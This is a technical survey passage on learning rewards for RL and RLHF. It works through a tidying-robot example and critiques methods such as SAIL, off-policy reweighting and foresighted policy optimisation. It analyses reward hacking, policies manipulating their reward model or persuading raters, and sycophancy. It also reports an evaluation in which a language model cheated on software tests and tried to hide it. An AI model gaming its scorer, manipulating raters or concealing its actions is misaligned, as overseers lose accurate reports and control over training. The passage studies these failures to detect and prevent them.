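| Success signal and a hint (Hu, Gupta and their colleagues) | Weight on the hint | Policy | No signal until the robot sometimes succeeds | Simulated hints may rely on measurements that a real robot lacks |
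| Success signal and a poor agent (UTILITY) | Correction to the reward | Constrained policy | Inferred reward is only one of many that fit | Needs further interaction, so far in simulation |
| Five demonstrations (FLORA) | Reward program | The program's numbers, with no policy | High score for a reward that ranks failures badly | Trains on the real arm, but hidden objects degrade the reward |

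## Retraining the reward on a language model's own output

Developers of language models often repeat the RLHF sequence, each time retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current policy's answers. This loop can be modelled as a Stackelberg game with either the reward or the policy as leader. If the reward leads, the designer chooses it by anticipating how the policy will adapt to it, as in the methods described so far. If the policy leads, its training accounts for how its answers will change the reward model at the next retraining.

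### Turning two levels into one

With the reward as leader, *SAIL* avoids the hypergradient by using the soft-response formula in reverse. With a KL penalty, the reward for answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

The normalising factor Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the preference model takes a difference of rewards. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

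p = σ(τ log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − τ log(π(B)/π_ref(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The policy's own probabilities define an *implicit reward*, so there is no separate reward model. A designer can adjust the policy directly until p matches people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of comparisons.

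Fixed comparisons still don't constrain behaviour they leave out. The tidying robot's original data compare only cleaning with idling. With these data, DPO at temperature 1 with a uniform reference policy makes the robot clean 2.23 times as often as it idles, but a robot that hides the dirt 90% of the time fits the data as well as one that never hides it.

*SAIL* therefore draws the answers from the policy in training. Write f for log p, evaluated for the answer that the person chose. The gradient has two parts:

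∇F = E[∇f] + E[f × (∇log π(A) + ∇log π(B))].

The first part is the DPO gradient on fresh answers. The second part is PARL's data term, which again rewards the policy for producing comparisons that are easy to predict. But neither part needs a Jacobian or a Hessian, because the policy's parameters are now the variables.

In *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (2024), Gaur, Bedi and colleagues object that the closed form assumes a *tabular* policy, which can set the probability of every answer separately, whereas a neural network cannot. They propose a two-policy penalty method like the one Gaur, Singh and colleagues analysed a year later, and prove a bound of about 1/ε^3.5 samples. Their contribution is mainly theoretical.

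The objection is partly right. Any policy that gives every answer some probability is the exact soft response to its own implicit reward, so *SAIL*'s single-level problem is still a valid bilevel problem for a neural network. However, *SAIL* searches only rewards whose soft response the network can represent. The designer can no longer choose a family of rewards separately, such as a simple one with a few interpretable features. *SAIL* also loses any guarantee of reaching the best policy, because the problem is no longer convex in the network's parameters.

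### Letting the model label its own answers

New answers from the policy need new preference labels. *SAIL* includes a version that avoids collecting them by taking each label from the policy's own implicit reward with probability λ, and otherwise from preferences estimated on the original data.

Self-labelling tends to make a model more certain, whether or not it is right. If the model supplied all the labels, it could raise the expected log-likelihood on a pair simply by moving its prediction towards 0 or 1. A mixture has a weaker form of the same problem. If the original data put the preference for cleaning over idling at 69% and λ is 0.3, the objective is highest when the model predicts 78%. (The gradient that *SAIL* prints for this part also leaves out a factor, the model's own probability of the label divided by the mixture's.)

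The experiments compare three versions with DPO. DDP uses the dataset's answers, but the policy supplies some of the labels. DPP also draws some answers from the policy. DPR draws answers from the policy and uses an existing reward model to label them. On Qwen1.5-0.5B, with the best settings, DDP raised the win rate over DPO's by 3.9%, DPP by 11.6% and DPR by 11.4%. Training took 12%, 86% and 189% longer than with DPO, respectively.

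The table gives results for two larger models. GPT-4 judged each answer against the preferred one in the dataset. MT-Bench is a separate set of 80 questions, scored out of 10.

| Training | Phi-3 (3.8B) win rate | Llama-3 (8B) win rate | Phi-3 MT-Bench | Llama-3 MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction tuning | 31.3% | 34.0% | 8.26 | 8.10 |
| DPO | 34.2% | 39.1% | 8.44 | 8.05 |
| DDP | 40.9% | 36.4% | 8.15 | 8.08 |
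| DPP | 46.7% | 50.4% | 8.55 | 8.33 |
| DPR | 42.3% | 47.2% | 8.37 | 8.61 |

The versions with fresh answers clearly have higher win rates than DPO, but DDP's win rate is not consistently higher. Its failure on Llama-3 looks like the overconfidence just described. There, DDP separated preferred from rejected answers by a larger margin of implicit reward than DPO did (4.30 against 3.32), yet its answers won less often.

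The gains are harder to credit to the bilevel formulation. DPP and DPR differ from DPO by using fresh answers and adding a gradient term, and these results do not separate the effects of the two changes. The abstract claims an improvement over iterative RLHF methods, but the main baseline is DPO, which does not train on fresh answers. Also, at the chosen settings, only 30% of the training examples for DPP and DPR came from the new distribution.

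### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues keep the reward model and the original labels, and change how much each comparison counts. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, uses *importance weights*. A comparison between answers A and B from the starting policy π₁ receives the weight

π(A)π(B) / (π₁(A)π₁(B)),

where π is the current policy. A pair counts for more if the current policy would produce it more often. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the reward that best fits comparisons from the current policy, without anyone labelling a new answer.

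The method depends on the old data containing the behaviour that matters now. Suppose the original tidying robot hid the dirt in one of every thousand rooms and otherwise cleaned and idled equally often, and the current one follows the policy for w = 1 and temperature 1. Among 1,000 old comparisons, about one compares cleaning with hiding. It has a weight of 342, while each of the roughly 500 comparisons between cleaning and idling has a weight of 0.25, so one person's answer would largely determine the reward. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many comparisons.

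To control this noise, they raise each weight to a power η. They left the weights unchanged in a small example with two-dimensional actions, where the method came close to the best policy in three stages while the standard procedure stalled. All the main language-model experiments used η = 0.001, which turns a weight of 342 into 1.006. The corrected reward model was therefore close to an ordinary one trained on the same data.

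The method still worked well. The table gives win rates against reference answers, judged by the larger reward model that also supplied the training labels. Each stage after the first begins with a reweighted refit. Standard RLHF uses PPO, or a variant called GRPO for the largest model.

| Task and model | DPO | Standard RLHF | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
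| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

A separate test used a different judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, which also labelled the training data. The win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 70.4% after three stages.

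Most of the improvement may come from a separate change to the KL penalty. At each new stage, Ackermann and colleagues also move the penalty's reference point from the starting policy to the latest one, which lets the policy move further from where it started. In an ablation on Pythia 1B, PPO alone won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with the moving reference won 67.5%, and the full method with two stages won 68.6%. The moving reference therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points. Varying η between 0.001 and 0.03 produced win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend. Both tests used a single random seed, so they cannot rule out a modest benefit from the weights. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO did not match the full method.

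According to the theory, the reward model should be refit after every policy update, but waiting for 100,000 training samples between refits worked better than waiting for 25,000 or 50,000. Ackermann and colleagues suspect this is because they reset the learner's value estimates at each refit, and the new estimates are inaccurate at first.

### Whether repeated rounds cure over-optimisation

Fresh labels should help more than reweighting the old data, because they can cover behaviour absent from it. Whether they help more depends on what the reward model can represent and which comparisons remain in its training data.

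Suppose the people judging the tidying robot know where the dirt went, and their choices follow the true values of 1, −1 and 0. They first compare cleaning with idling and choose cleaning 73% of the time, which gives w = 1.25. At temperature 0.1 the robot hides the dirt 92% of the time, and the mean true value is −0.85. In the next round people compare the robot's own behaviour, which is almost entirely cleaning and hiding, and choose cleaning over hiding 88% of the time.

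If the reward can only be w times visible tidiness, and the fit uses only the new comparisons, w becomes −10 and the robot idles in every room. Every later comparison is then between two untouched rooms, so the reward model learns nothing more and the true value stays at 0. If the reward can also penalise hidden dirt, and the fit keeps the old comparisons, the fit recovers all three true values and the robot cleans almost every room. Without the old comparisons, the fit for this second reward would still show that cleaning is better than hiding by 2, but it would have almost no information about idling.

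Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, found the same two influences in a simulation. Their policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the true score peaked at one target point and fell steeply around it. At each of 4,000 iterations, a small neural network learned the reward from the latest 50 samples, five of them new. The policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away from it. Enlarging the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely prevented this drift. Keeping every past sample also largely prevented it, although enlarging the store from 1 to 500 samples did not reliably help.

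Repeated retraining can therefore fix over-optimisation in a simple setting, without any calculation of how the policy and reward affect each other. This is harder to achieve with a language model, because nobody knows whether the reward model is large enough to represent what people want.

### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues trace the failure to something missing from the policy's gradient. They let the policy, with parameters θ, lead. The reward model follows by choosing the parameters w*(θ) that minimise its error on the policy's answers. For simplicity they start with numerical scores instead of comparisons. If U(y) is the raters' score for answer y, the reward model minimises

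L(θ, w) = E[½(r(y; w) − U(y))²] + a regularisation term,

and the policy maximises the learned reward that it will receive after retraining:

F(θ) = E[r(y; w*(θ))] − τ × KL divergence from the reference policy.

The answers in both averages come from the policy. Changing θ has a direct effect on F, which ordinary training follows, and an indirect effect through the retrained reward:

∇F = standard policy gradient + (dw*/dθ)ᵀ g, where g = E[∇_w r(y)].

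The second part is the *steering term*. Implicit differentiation gives the Jacobian. If H is the Hessian of L with respect to w and ℓ(y) is the error on one answer, then

dw*/dθ = E[−H⁻¹∇_w ℓ(y) × ∇_θ log π(y)ᵀ].

The vector −H⁻¹∇ℓ(y) is known in statistics as an *influence function*. It measures how the fitted parameters move when y gets slightly more weight in the training data. The steering term now has the form of an ordinary policy gradient, so one can read it as an extra reward s(y) for each answer. With squared error, ∇ℓ(y) = (r(y) − U(y))∇r(y), and therefore

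effective reward = r(y) + s(y), with s(y) = k(y)(U(y) − r(y)) and k(y) = gᵀH⁻¹∇r(y).

The factor k(y) measures how much the policy's average learned reward rises, after retraining, when the raters' score for y goes up.

Standard training drops s(y). This can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call *alignment collapse*, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, the reward model retrains on the resulting answers, and the loop settles far from what people want. Even if retraining corrects one error, the policy may already have moved to another region where the reward model is unreliable. They prove that, for a linear reward and a policy that fully optimises it at every round, the policy never leaves the direction set by the reward's initial weights. It settles beyond the best point in that direction.

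They describe a policy that follows the full gradient as naturally self-correcting, because it discounts answers that the reward model currently overestimates. By the formula, this is true only when k(y) is positive, and an overestimated answer earns a bonus when k(y) is negative.

### When foresight corrects the policy

There is an important case in which foresight works perfectly. Suppose the reward model has an adjustable offset, a number added to every score, and the regularisation does not penalise it. At the best fit, the derivative of L with respect to the offset is zero, which means that E[r(y)] = E[U(y)]. The average learned reward on the policy's own answers equals the average score that raters give them. So

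F(θ) = E[U(y)] − τ × KL divergence.

A policy that maximises the learned reward after retraining then also maximises the raters' scores. In this case, k(y) is 1 for every answer, and the effective reward equals U(y).

The tidying robot example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the reward is w times visible tidiness plus an offset, raters score the true values, and the robot initially takes all three actions equally often.

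| Action | Raters' score | Learned reward | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | −0.071 | 1.071 | 1 |
| Hide | −1 | −0.143 | −0.857 | −1 |
| Idle | 0 | 0.214 | −0.214 | 0 |

The robot would learn to idle if it were trained on the learned reward alone, because no reward of this kind ranks cleaning first. It learns to clean when the steering term is added.

The correction uses s(y), and calculating s(y) requires the raters' score for every answer in the policy update. A reward model is meant to avoid collecting those scores, and someone who had them could train on them directly.

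### When foresight rewards manipulation

Without the offset, the average learned reward need not match the average score, and the policy may gain by making the reward model wrong. Suppose a robot can either clean a room, which raises the room's tidiness by 1, or make a mess, which lowers it by 1. The learned reward is w times the change in tidiness. Raters score cleaning at 1 and making a mess at −5.

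If the robot always cleans, retraining gives w = 1. If it makes a mess in a fraction p of rooms, the low scores for those rooms lead the reward model to weight tidiness much more heavily, and w rises to 1 + 4p. The robot then collects a larger reward in the rooms it cleans. Its average learned reward is (1 + 4p)(1 − 2p), which is highest at p = 1/8.

| Policy | w after retraining | Mean learned reward | Mean true value |
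|---|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Make a mess in one room in eight | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.25 |

Under the standard loop, which ignores the steering term, the robot cleans every room once w is positive. The foresighted robot makes a mess in some rooms to inflate the reward for the others. At the always-clean policy, the reward model predicts −1 for a mess and raters give −5, so the model overestimates by 4. Because k is also −1, the steering term for making a mess is +4. This brings the effective reward for making a mess to 3, compared with 1 for cleaning.

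This example satisfies Gauthier and colleagues' assumptions, since the reward model's loss is smooth and strongly convex and the robot's best policy gives both actions some probability. A KL penalty would shrink the manipulation if the reference policy rarely made a mess, but a small penalty would not remove it. Adding an offset to the reward model would remove it, because the model could then fit both scores exactly.

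Reward models for language models usually train on comparisons, and an offset gives no protection there because it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Suppose people compare the robot's room with an untouched one, choosing the cleaned room 62% of the time and the messy room 0.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to values of 0.5 and −5. A robot that always cleans has a mean learned reward of 0.5. If it makes a mess in one room in ten, that mean rises to 0.529 while the mean true value falls to −0.05. The incentive to make messes is weaker than with numerical scores because predicted probabilities level off near 0 and 1. If people chose the cleaned room 73% of the time, a robot that always cleaned would gain nothing by making an occasional mess.

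Gauthier and colleagues partly recognise this. They note that an answer gets a positive bonus when producing it leads the reward model to overestimate that answer, and they call sycophancy an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimates. These remarks are hard to reconcile with the general claim that foresight guards against reward hacking.

This kind of manipulation requires a policy with varied behaviour, so that some answers can be sacrificed for others. A policy that always gives the same answer cannot do it, because retraining moves the reward for that answer to the answer's score. Gauthier and colleagues tested foresight in two simulations, both close to this safe case. In one, the policy is a single point, and in the other, it samples from a small region that shrinks during training. A language model's behaviour is more varied, since it answers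 many different prompts in many different ways.

### Foresighted policy optimisation

The method that Gauthier and colleagues propose, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds a multiple of the steering term to the policy's objective. The exact term needs H⁻¹, so they simplify it. They replace H with the identity matrix, replace the average gradient g with the gradient for the answer itself, and use the reward model's current parameters instead of the retrained ones. With numerical scores this leaves

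relaxed correction = (U(y) − r(y)) × ‖∇r(y)‖².

The factor k(y) has become a squared length, which cannot be negative, so the relaxed correction always discounts overestimates and favours underestimates. For the robot that can make a mess, it subtracts 4 where the exact term adds 4. The second simplification therefore gives the relaxed version a self-correcting property that the exact term lacks. The relaxed correction is better understood as a penalty for estimated error than as an approximation to the policy leader's true gradient.

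Gauthier and colleagues checked the effect of dropping the inverse Hessian from the correction in the simulation with a neural reward model. The corrections with and without it pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.956. However, the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 points they examined, which contradicts the assumption of strong convexity. The policy in that simulation produced nearly identical outputs, so replacing the average gradient with an answer's own would also have made little difference, but this would not hold for a policy with varied outputs.

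For comparisons, the relaxed correction is

−(p − q) × ∇r(y)·(∇r(y) − ∇r(y′)),

where y′ is the answer from the reference policy, p is the predicted probability that y wins, and q is the true one. The guarantee about the sign is lost here. If the reward has a single feature with the value 1 for y and 2 for y′, the product of gradients is 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, and an answer that the model overrates gets a bonus.

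Both formulas need the true score or preference. A *lookahead* version instead estimates the error from the reward model's latest change. When a training step lowers the reward for an answer, the earlier reward was probably too high. With numerical scores, the correction is therefore the latest reward for y minus the previous model's reward for y. This reasoning holds when the training step used that same answer, and Gauthier and colleagues extend it to new answers as an approximation.

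### The language-model test

The policy in their main test was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with a billion parameters. The reward model was a pretrained network in which only the final layer, or head, kept learning. Each of 500 iterations used one prompt:

1. The policy wrote eight answers of at most 32 tokens, and a frozen model, the *oracle*, wrote a reference answer.
2. The standard loop picked the answer with the highest learned reward. The FPO versions added their correction before picking.
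3. The reward model trained on the oracle's preference between the chosen answer and the reference.
4. The policy trained to make the chosen answer more likely.

The trained models then answered all 817 prompts in TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common falsehoods. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers without labels showing which method produced them.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's share of untied |
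|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard loop | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard loop | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, with all three models at about 49% on the MMLU benchmark.

The relaxed version's lead over the standard loop is too large to be chance variation between prompts. But the relaxed version used much more information, because it queried the oracle about all eight candidates at each iteration, while the standard loop queried the oracle only about the candidate it had picked. A fairer baseline would use the same number of oracle calls to choose answers directly or to train the reward model.

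The oracle was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model that the policy started from, and it chose whichever answer it rated more probable word by word. Using it could therefore help simply by keeping the policy close to that model. Gauthier and colleagues do not report how the original model performed, so the comparison does not show whether FPO improved the model or the standard loop made it worse. The judge was also instructed to penalise confident false statements, which favours a model that declines to answer. The relaxed version declined in four of the ten published examples, including one about the name of the United Arab Emirates.

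Developers could use the lookahead version without an oracle for choosing answers, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Counting each tie as half a win, it scored 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Each method had only one training run, with the same random seed, so none of these tests measures how much results vary between runs. In the third comparison, the relaxed version beat lookahead by slightly more than it beat the standard loop, which adds to the doubt. In lookahead's favour, its estimate had the same sign as the reward model's actual error for 93% of candidate answers, and it changed which answer the loop chose in 224 of the 500 iterations.

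None of this tests whether a language model with exact foresight would manipulate its reward. The set-up would have suited such a test because only the head is trained, so the reward is linear in the trained parameters, the loss is convex, and the Hessian is small enough to invert.

### Rigging and influence

Armstrong and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways a policy can interfere with the learning of its own reward. A learning process is *riggable* if the policy can change which reward the process will learn on average. It is *influenceable* if what it learns depends on anything besides fixed facts, such as what people already want, which the policy can help uncover but not change. A process that only uncovers fixed facts cannot be rigged, because the average belief after seeing evidence equals the belief beforehand. But a process that cannot be rigged may still be influenceable. For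 example, if people are equally likely to want the kitchen or the bathroom cleaned, a robot that replaces their answer with a coin toss has influenced the process without rigging it.

The robot that makes a mess is rigging, because the raters' scores never change but w can be anything from 1 to 5 depending on how often the robot makes a mess. This is possible only because the reward model cannot fit both scores. If r(y) equals U(y) for every answer, the steering term is zero, which agrees with the simulation in which a larger reward model removed most of the collapse. With an offset and squared error, a policy may still change w, as the three-action robot can, but it gains nothing from doing so beyond the scores it receives.

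Foresight does not help when the scores themselves are wrong. If raters see only a photograph, they score the tidying robot's actions at 0.8, 1 and 0. The reward model fits these scores perfectly whatever the robot does, so the process is not riggable. The exact and relaxed corrections are therefore both zero, and the robot learns to hide the dirt.

Influence over the raters is a worse problem, because foresight can create a reason to seek it. Gauthier and colleagues assume that people's judgement of an answer depends only on the prompt and the answer. Suppose instead that a robot can persuade people over time that a room with hidden dirt counts as well kept, which raises their score for hiding from −1 to 2. With an offset and full foresight, the robot maximises the average score people will give, so it persuades them and then hides the dirt for a reward of 2 instead of cleaning for 1. The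 lookahead correction would also favour hiding, because it adds a bonus to any answer whose learned reward has just risen, and the reward for hiding would rise as people changed their minds.

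## Checking for over-optimisation and correcting it

In a bilevel problem, a high learned reward with a low true value can result from any of three faults. The family of rewards may contain none that separates good behaviour from bad, the upper-level evidence may not show the difference, or the deployed learner may differ from the one modelled at the lower level. Each fault needs a different repair. For example, if a judge needs to look under the rug to tell whether a room is clean, more photographs of the room won't help. Even a better judge won't help if the reward can depend only on visible tidiness.

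### Finding the source of the problem

The designer should first confirm that there is a problem, by training a fresh learner on the final reward and having someone with full information inspect what it does, especially where the learned reward is highest. If the true value is low, three tests can locate the fault:

1. Compare the learner's behaviour with the response that the lower level predicted. A large difference means that the model of the learner was wrong.
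2. If the prediction was right, ask the usual judges to score the behaviour that the informed inspector has just seen. If they score it highly, the evidence is at fault.
3. If everyone agrees that the behaviour is bad, look for any reward in the family that ranks the inspected behaviours correctly. If there is none, the family is too narrow.

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, finding weights that give the correct ranking is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. If such weights exist, the bilevel solver failed to find them, perhaps because it stopped at a poor stationary point.

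The tidying robot can show all three faults. If visible tidiness is the only feature, no value of w gives cleaning the highest reward. For every positive w, the robot hides the dirt more often than it cleans, so its mean true value is negative at any temperature.

If we add the sensor for hidden dirt but the upper level scores each policy by the mean visible tidiness in photographs, the family contains good rewards, but the upper level selects against them. With w = 1 and temperature 1, raising the penalty c lowers the photographic score at a rate of 0.111 and raises the true value at a rate of 0.419. If c can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper level selects c = −1, which rewards the robot for hiding dirt. The robot then scores 0.864 on visible tidiness and −0.486 on true value. With c = 1, it would score 0.658 on visible tidiness and 0.290 on true value.

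The fault can also lie in the model of the learner. With the reward that fitted the demonstrations, w = c = 3.61, the robot cleans 90% of the time. Suppose the deployed robot can also throw out everything in the room, including things the owner wants to keep. The room then looks tidier than ever, with visible tidiness of 1.2 and no hidden dirt, but the true value is −1. The reward is 4.33 for this action and 2.89 for cleaning, so at temperature 1 the robot throws everything out 79% of the time and cleans 19%. The mean true value falls from 0.85 to −0.62.

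Refitting the reward with the new action on the list would not solve this, because no w would then rank cleaning first, whatever the value of c. The new action has shown that the family of rewards lacks a feature for lost belongings, which the designer has to add. The tests are therefore worth repeating after each repair.

### Language models that exploit their scorers

Recent evaluations show that a score can depend heavily on whether the scorer detects gaming. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on how one scores the model's attempts to cheat.

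| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. According to R&D World, METR's standard rule is to count them as failures, and the rate of detected cheating was higher than for any public model METR had evaluated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the testing software, found solutions it was not meant to see, and tried to hide what it had done.

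If the upper level counted only passed tests, it would therefore give this model's behaviour a score, in hours, more than 20 times as high as if it also checked how the model passed. The results show that a capable system can find flaws in a carefully designed scorer, but not which training reward produced the cheating or whether a bilevel method would have prevented it. The model's attempts to hide what it did are a further problem, because a designer who relies on records that the learner can alter may not notice the cheating.

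### When a learned reward is safe to optimise

The strictest standard would require that raising the learned reward can never lower the true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* on a set of policies if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

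"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates unhackable rewards with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A learned reward that omits only the kitchen is unhackable, because any plan it ranks strictly higher than another is at least as good under the true reward. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. In this example, omitting rooms is harmless only if their total value is no greater than the value of any single room kept.

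That example allows only definite plans. If the robot can also choose at random, with any probabilities, the standard is almost impossible to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards can then be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives all policies the same value. For a single choice, expected reward is a linear function of the action probabilities, so unless the two rewards agree up to scale and an added constant, some small shift of probability raises one and lowers the other. The same argument applies to longer tasks, with the action probabilities replaced by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. Considering only policies that score well on the learned reward does not help, because small shifts in every direction are still possible within that set.

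For the tidying robot, cleaning, hiding and idling have learned rewards of 0.8w, w − c and 0, and true values of 1, −1 and 0. The learned rewards are a positive multiple of the true values only when w is positive and c = 1.8w. The fit to the demonstrations, w = c = 3.61, doesn't meet this condition, so it is hackable. A policy that cleans half the time and otherwise idles has a learned reward of 1.45 and a true value of 0.5. Switching to one that cleans 60% of the time and otherwise hides the dirt raises the learned reward to 1.73 but lowers the true value to 0.2.

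But a robot with a soft response would never move from the first of these policies to the second. With this reward it hides and idles equally often, and lowering the temperature makes it clean more, so the true value rises steadily. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking. They suggest weighting misranked policies by how likely training is to reach them. A bilevel method estimates this likelihood when it models the learner's response, so it can accept a reward that fails the strict test. How well this protects against hacking depends on how accurate the model is, as we saw with the robot that threw everything out.

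### Why an accurate reward can still train a bad policy

A different standard is how accurate the reward is on average. The starting robot in the reweighting example hides the dirt in one room in a thousand and otherwise cleans and idles equally often. Suppose a reward fitted to its behaviour gives the correct 1 for cleaning and 0 for idling, but 1.5 instead of −1 for hiding the dirt. The reward's average absolute error is only 0.0025, but a learner that maximises it will always hide the dirt. The *regret*, the gap between the best achievable true value and the learner's, is then 2.

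For a single choice there is a simple bound. If e is the average absolute error and p is the smallest probability that any action has in the data, then

regret ≤ e/p.

The learner prefers its chosen action to the truly best one only if the errors on those two actions add up to at least the regret. Each of those errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least p, so the regret is at most e/p, which is 2.5 in this example. A small enough error guarantees a small regret, but how small the error must be depends on the probability of the rarest action, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers that almost never occur. Fluri and colleagues (2025) study this mismatch between error and regret in general.

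If the learned reward matches informed numerical scores on the trained policy's own behaviour, the policy's learned reward equals its true value, so the policy cannot be earning credit for something worthless. It may still be missing something better, because the reward can be wrong about behaviour the policy doesn't try. For example, a robot that idles in every room can have a perfectly accurate reward for idling and a badly wrong one for cleaning. Ackermann and colleagues therefore do not claim that their importance weights, which aim at accuracy on current behaviour, will always lead to the best policy. A bilevel fit to on-policy data also needs exploration, or older comparisons, to correct rewards that are too low.

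### A guarantee relative to a starting policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, look for a standard between perfect agreement and average accuracy. They start from how designers choose a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want. Under ordinary driving, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes. They require a positive correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions that a *base policy* visits. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy then produces a policy with lower true reward than the base policy.

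This definition excludes rewards that were never sensible, and it sets a clear threshold for failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold and proves that a policy optimal for its repaired proxy does at least as well as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

Even a correlation of 0.99 between visible tidiness and true value does not prevent hacking. The correlation is this high for the starting robot because it almost never hides the dirt. A learner that maximises visible tidiness always hides the dirt, and the true value drops from 0.4985 to −1.

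What prevents it is a limit on how far the learner departs from the base policy. Let μ(s, a) be the policy's *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s, and let μ₀ be the same for the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence* between them is

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀.

Split the true reward into a part that the proxy predicts linearly and a remainder. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average under the new policy cannot exceed its standard deviation times the square root of χ². With each improvement measured in standard deviations under the base policy, this gives

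improvement in true reward ≥ ρ × improvement in proxy − √((1 − ρ²)χ²).

The weaker the correlation, the more a given departure can lower the true value. For a robot that always cleans, χ² is 1.0 and the bound guarantees that the true value rises by at least 0.42. The actual rise is 0.50. For a robot that always hides the dirt, χ² is 999 and the bound allows a fall of up to 1.501. The actual fall is 1.499.

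The usual KL divergence differs much less between these two policies, at 0.69 and 6.9, which is one reason Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty. They also recommend comparing occupancy measures instead of action probabilities, because a single unusual action can put a learner in unfamiliar states for the rest of the task. Suppose a robot takes a turn that the base policy takes once in a thousand runs, then copies the base policy for 1,000 steps. Its average KL divergence per step is about 0.007, although it spends nearly all its time somewhere the base policy rarely goes.

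A discriminator estimates the divergence, as in GAIL. Regularising occupancy measures gave higher true reward than regularising action distributions in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF. The chi-squared version also tended to be less sensitive to the size of the penalty.

A bilevel method could use the bound directly by computing ρ and χ² for each candidate reward and choosing the one with the largest guaranteed improvement. However, ρ is hard to estimate. If the designer inspects 500 of the starting robot's rooms, there is a 61% chance that none contains hidden dirt. The estimated correlation would then be exactly 1, and the bound would wrongly guarantee an improvement from a robot that always hides dirt.

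### Limiting departure and keeping a trusted check

The strength of a KL penalty determines whether the learner improves on the reference policy or exploits the reward. The table shows the tidying robot trained on visible tidiness alone, with the starting robot's policy as the reference.

| Temperature (penalty strength) | Clean | Hide | Idle | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting robot | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.499 |
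| 1 | 0.689 | 0.002 | 0.310 | 0.687 |
| 0.1 | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.000 | 0.971 |
| 0.02 | 0.022 | 0.978 | 0.000 | −0.956 |

With a moderate penalty, even a reward that ranks hiding first produces a robot that nearly always cleans. The reference policy supplies the information that hiding is bad, so a reference that often hid the dirt would not help. A strong penalty also keeps the reference policy's faults, including needless idling.

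The designer cannot use the learned reward to choose the best penalty, because the reward keeps rising down the table. The designer needs a trusted signal that was not used to fit the reward, such as inspections by someone who looks under the rug. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using a learned reward to obtain a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

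The number of rooms to inspect depends on how rare the fault is. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, an inspector must check 59 rooms if the robot hides the dirt in 5% of them, and 299 if it does so in 1%. Inspections also become less reliable when the designer reuses them. If a bad reward passes with probability 5% and the designer tries 20 bad rewards, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The inspections are then part of the upper level, and the designer needs new ones.

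### Worst-case and regularised rewards

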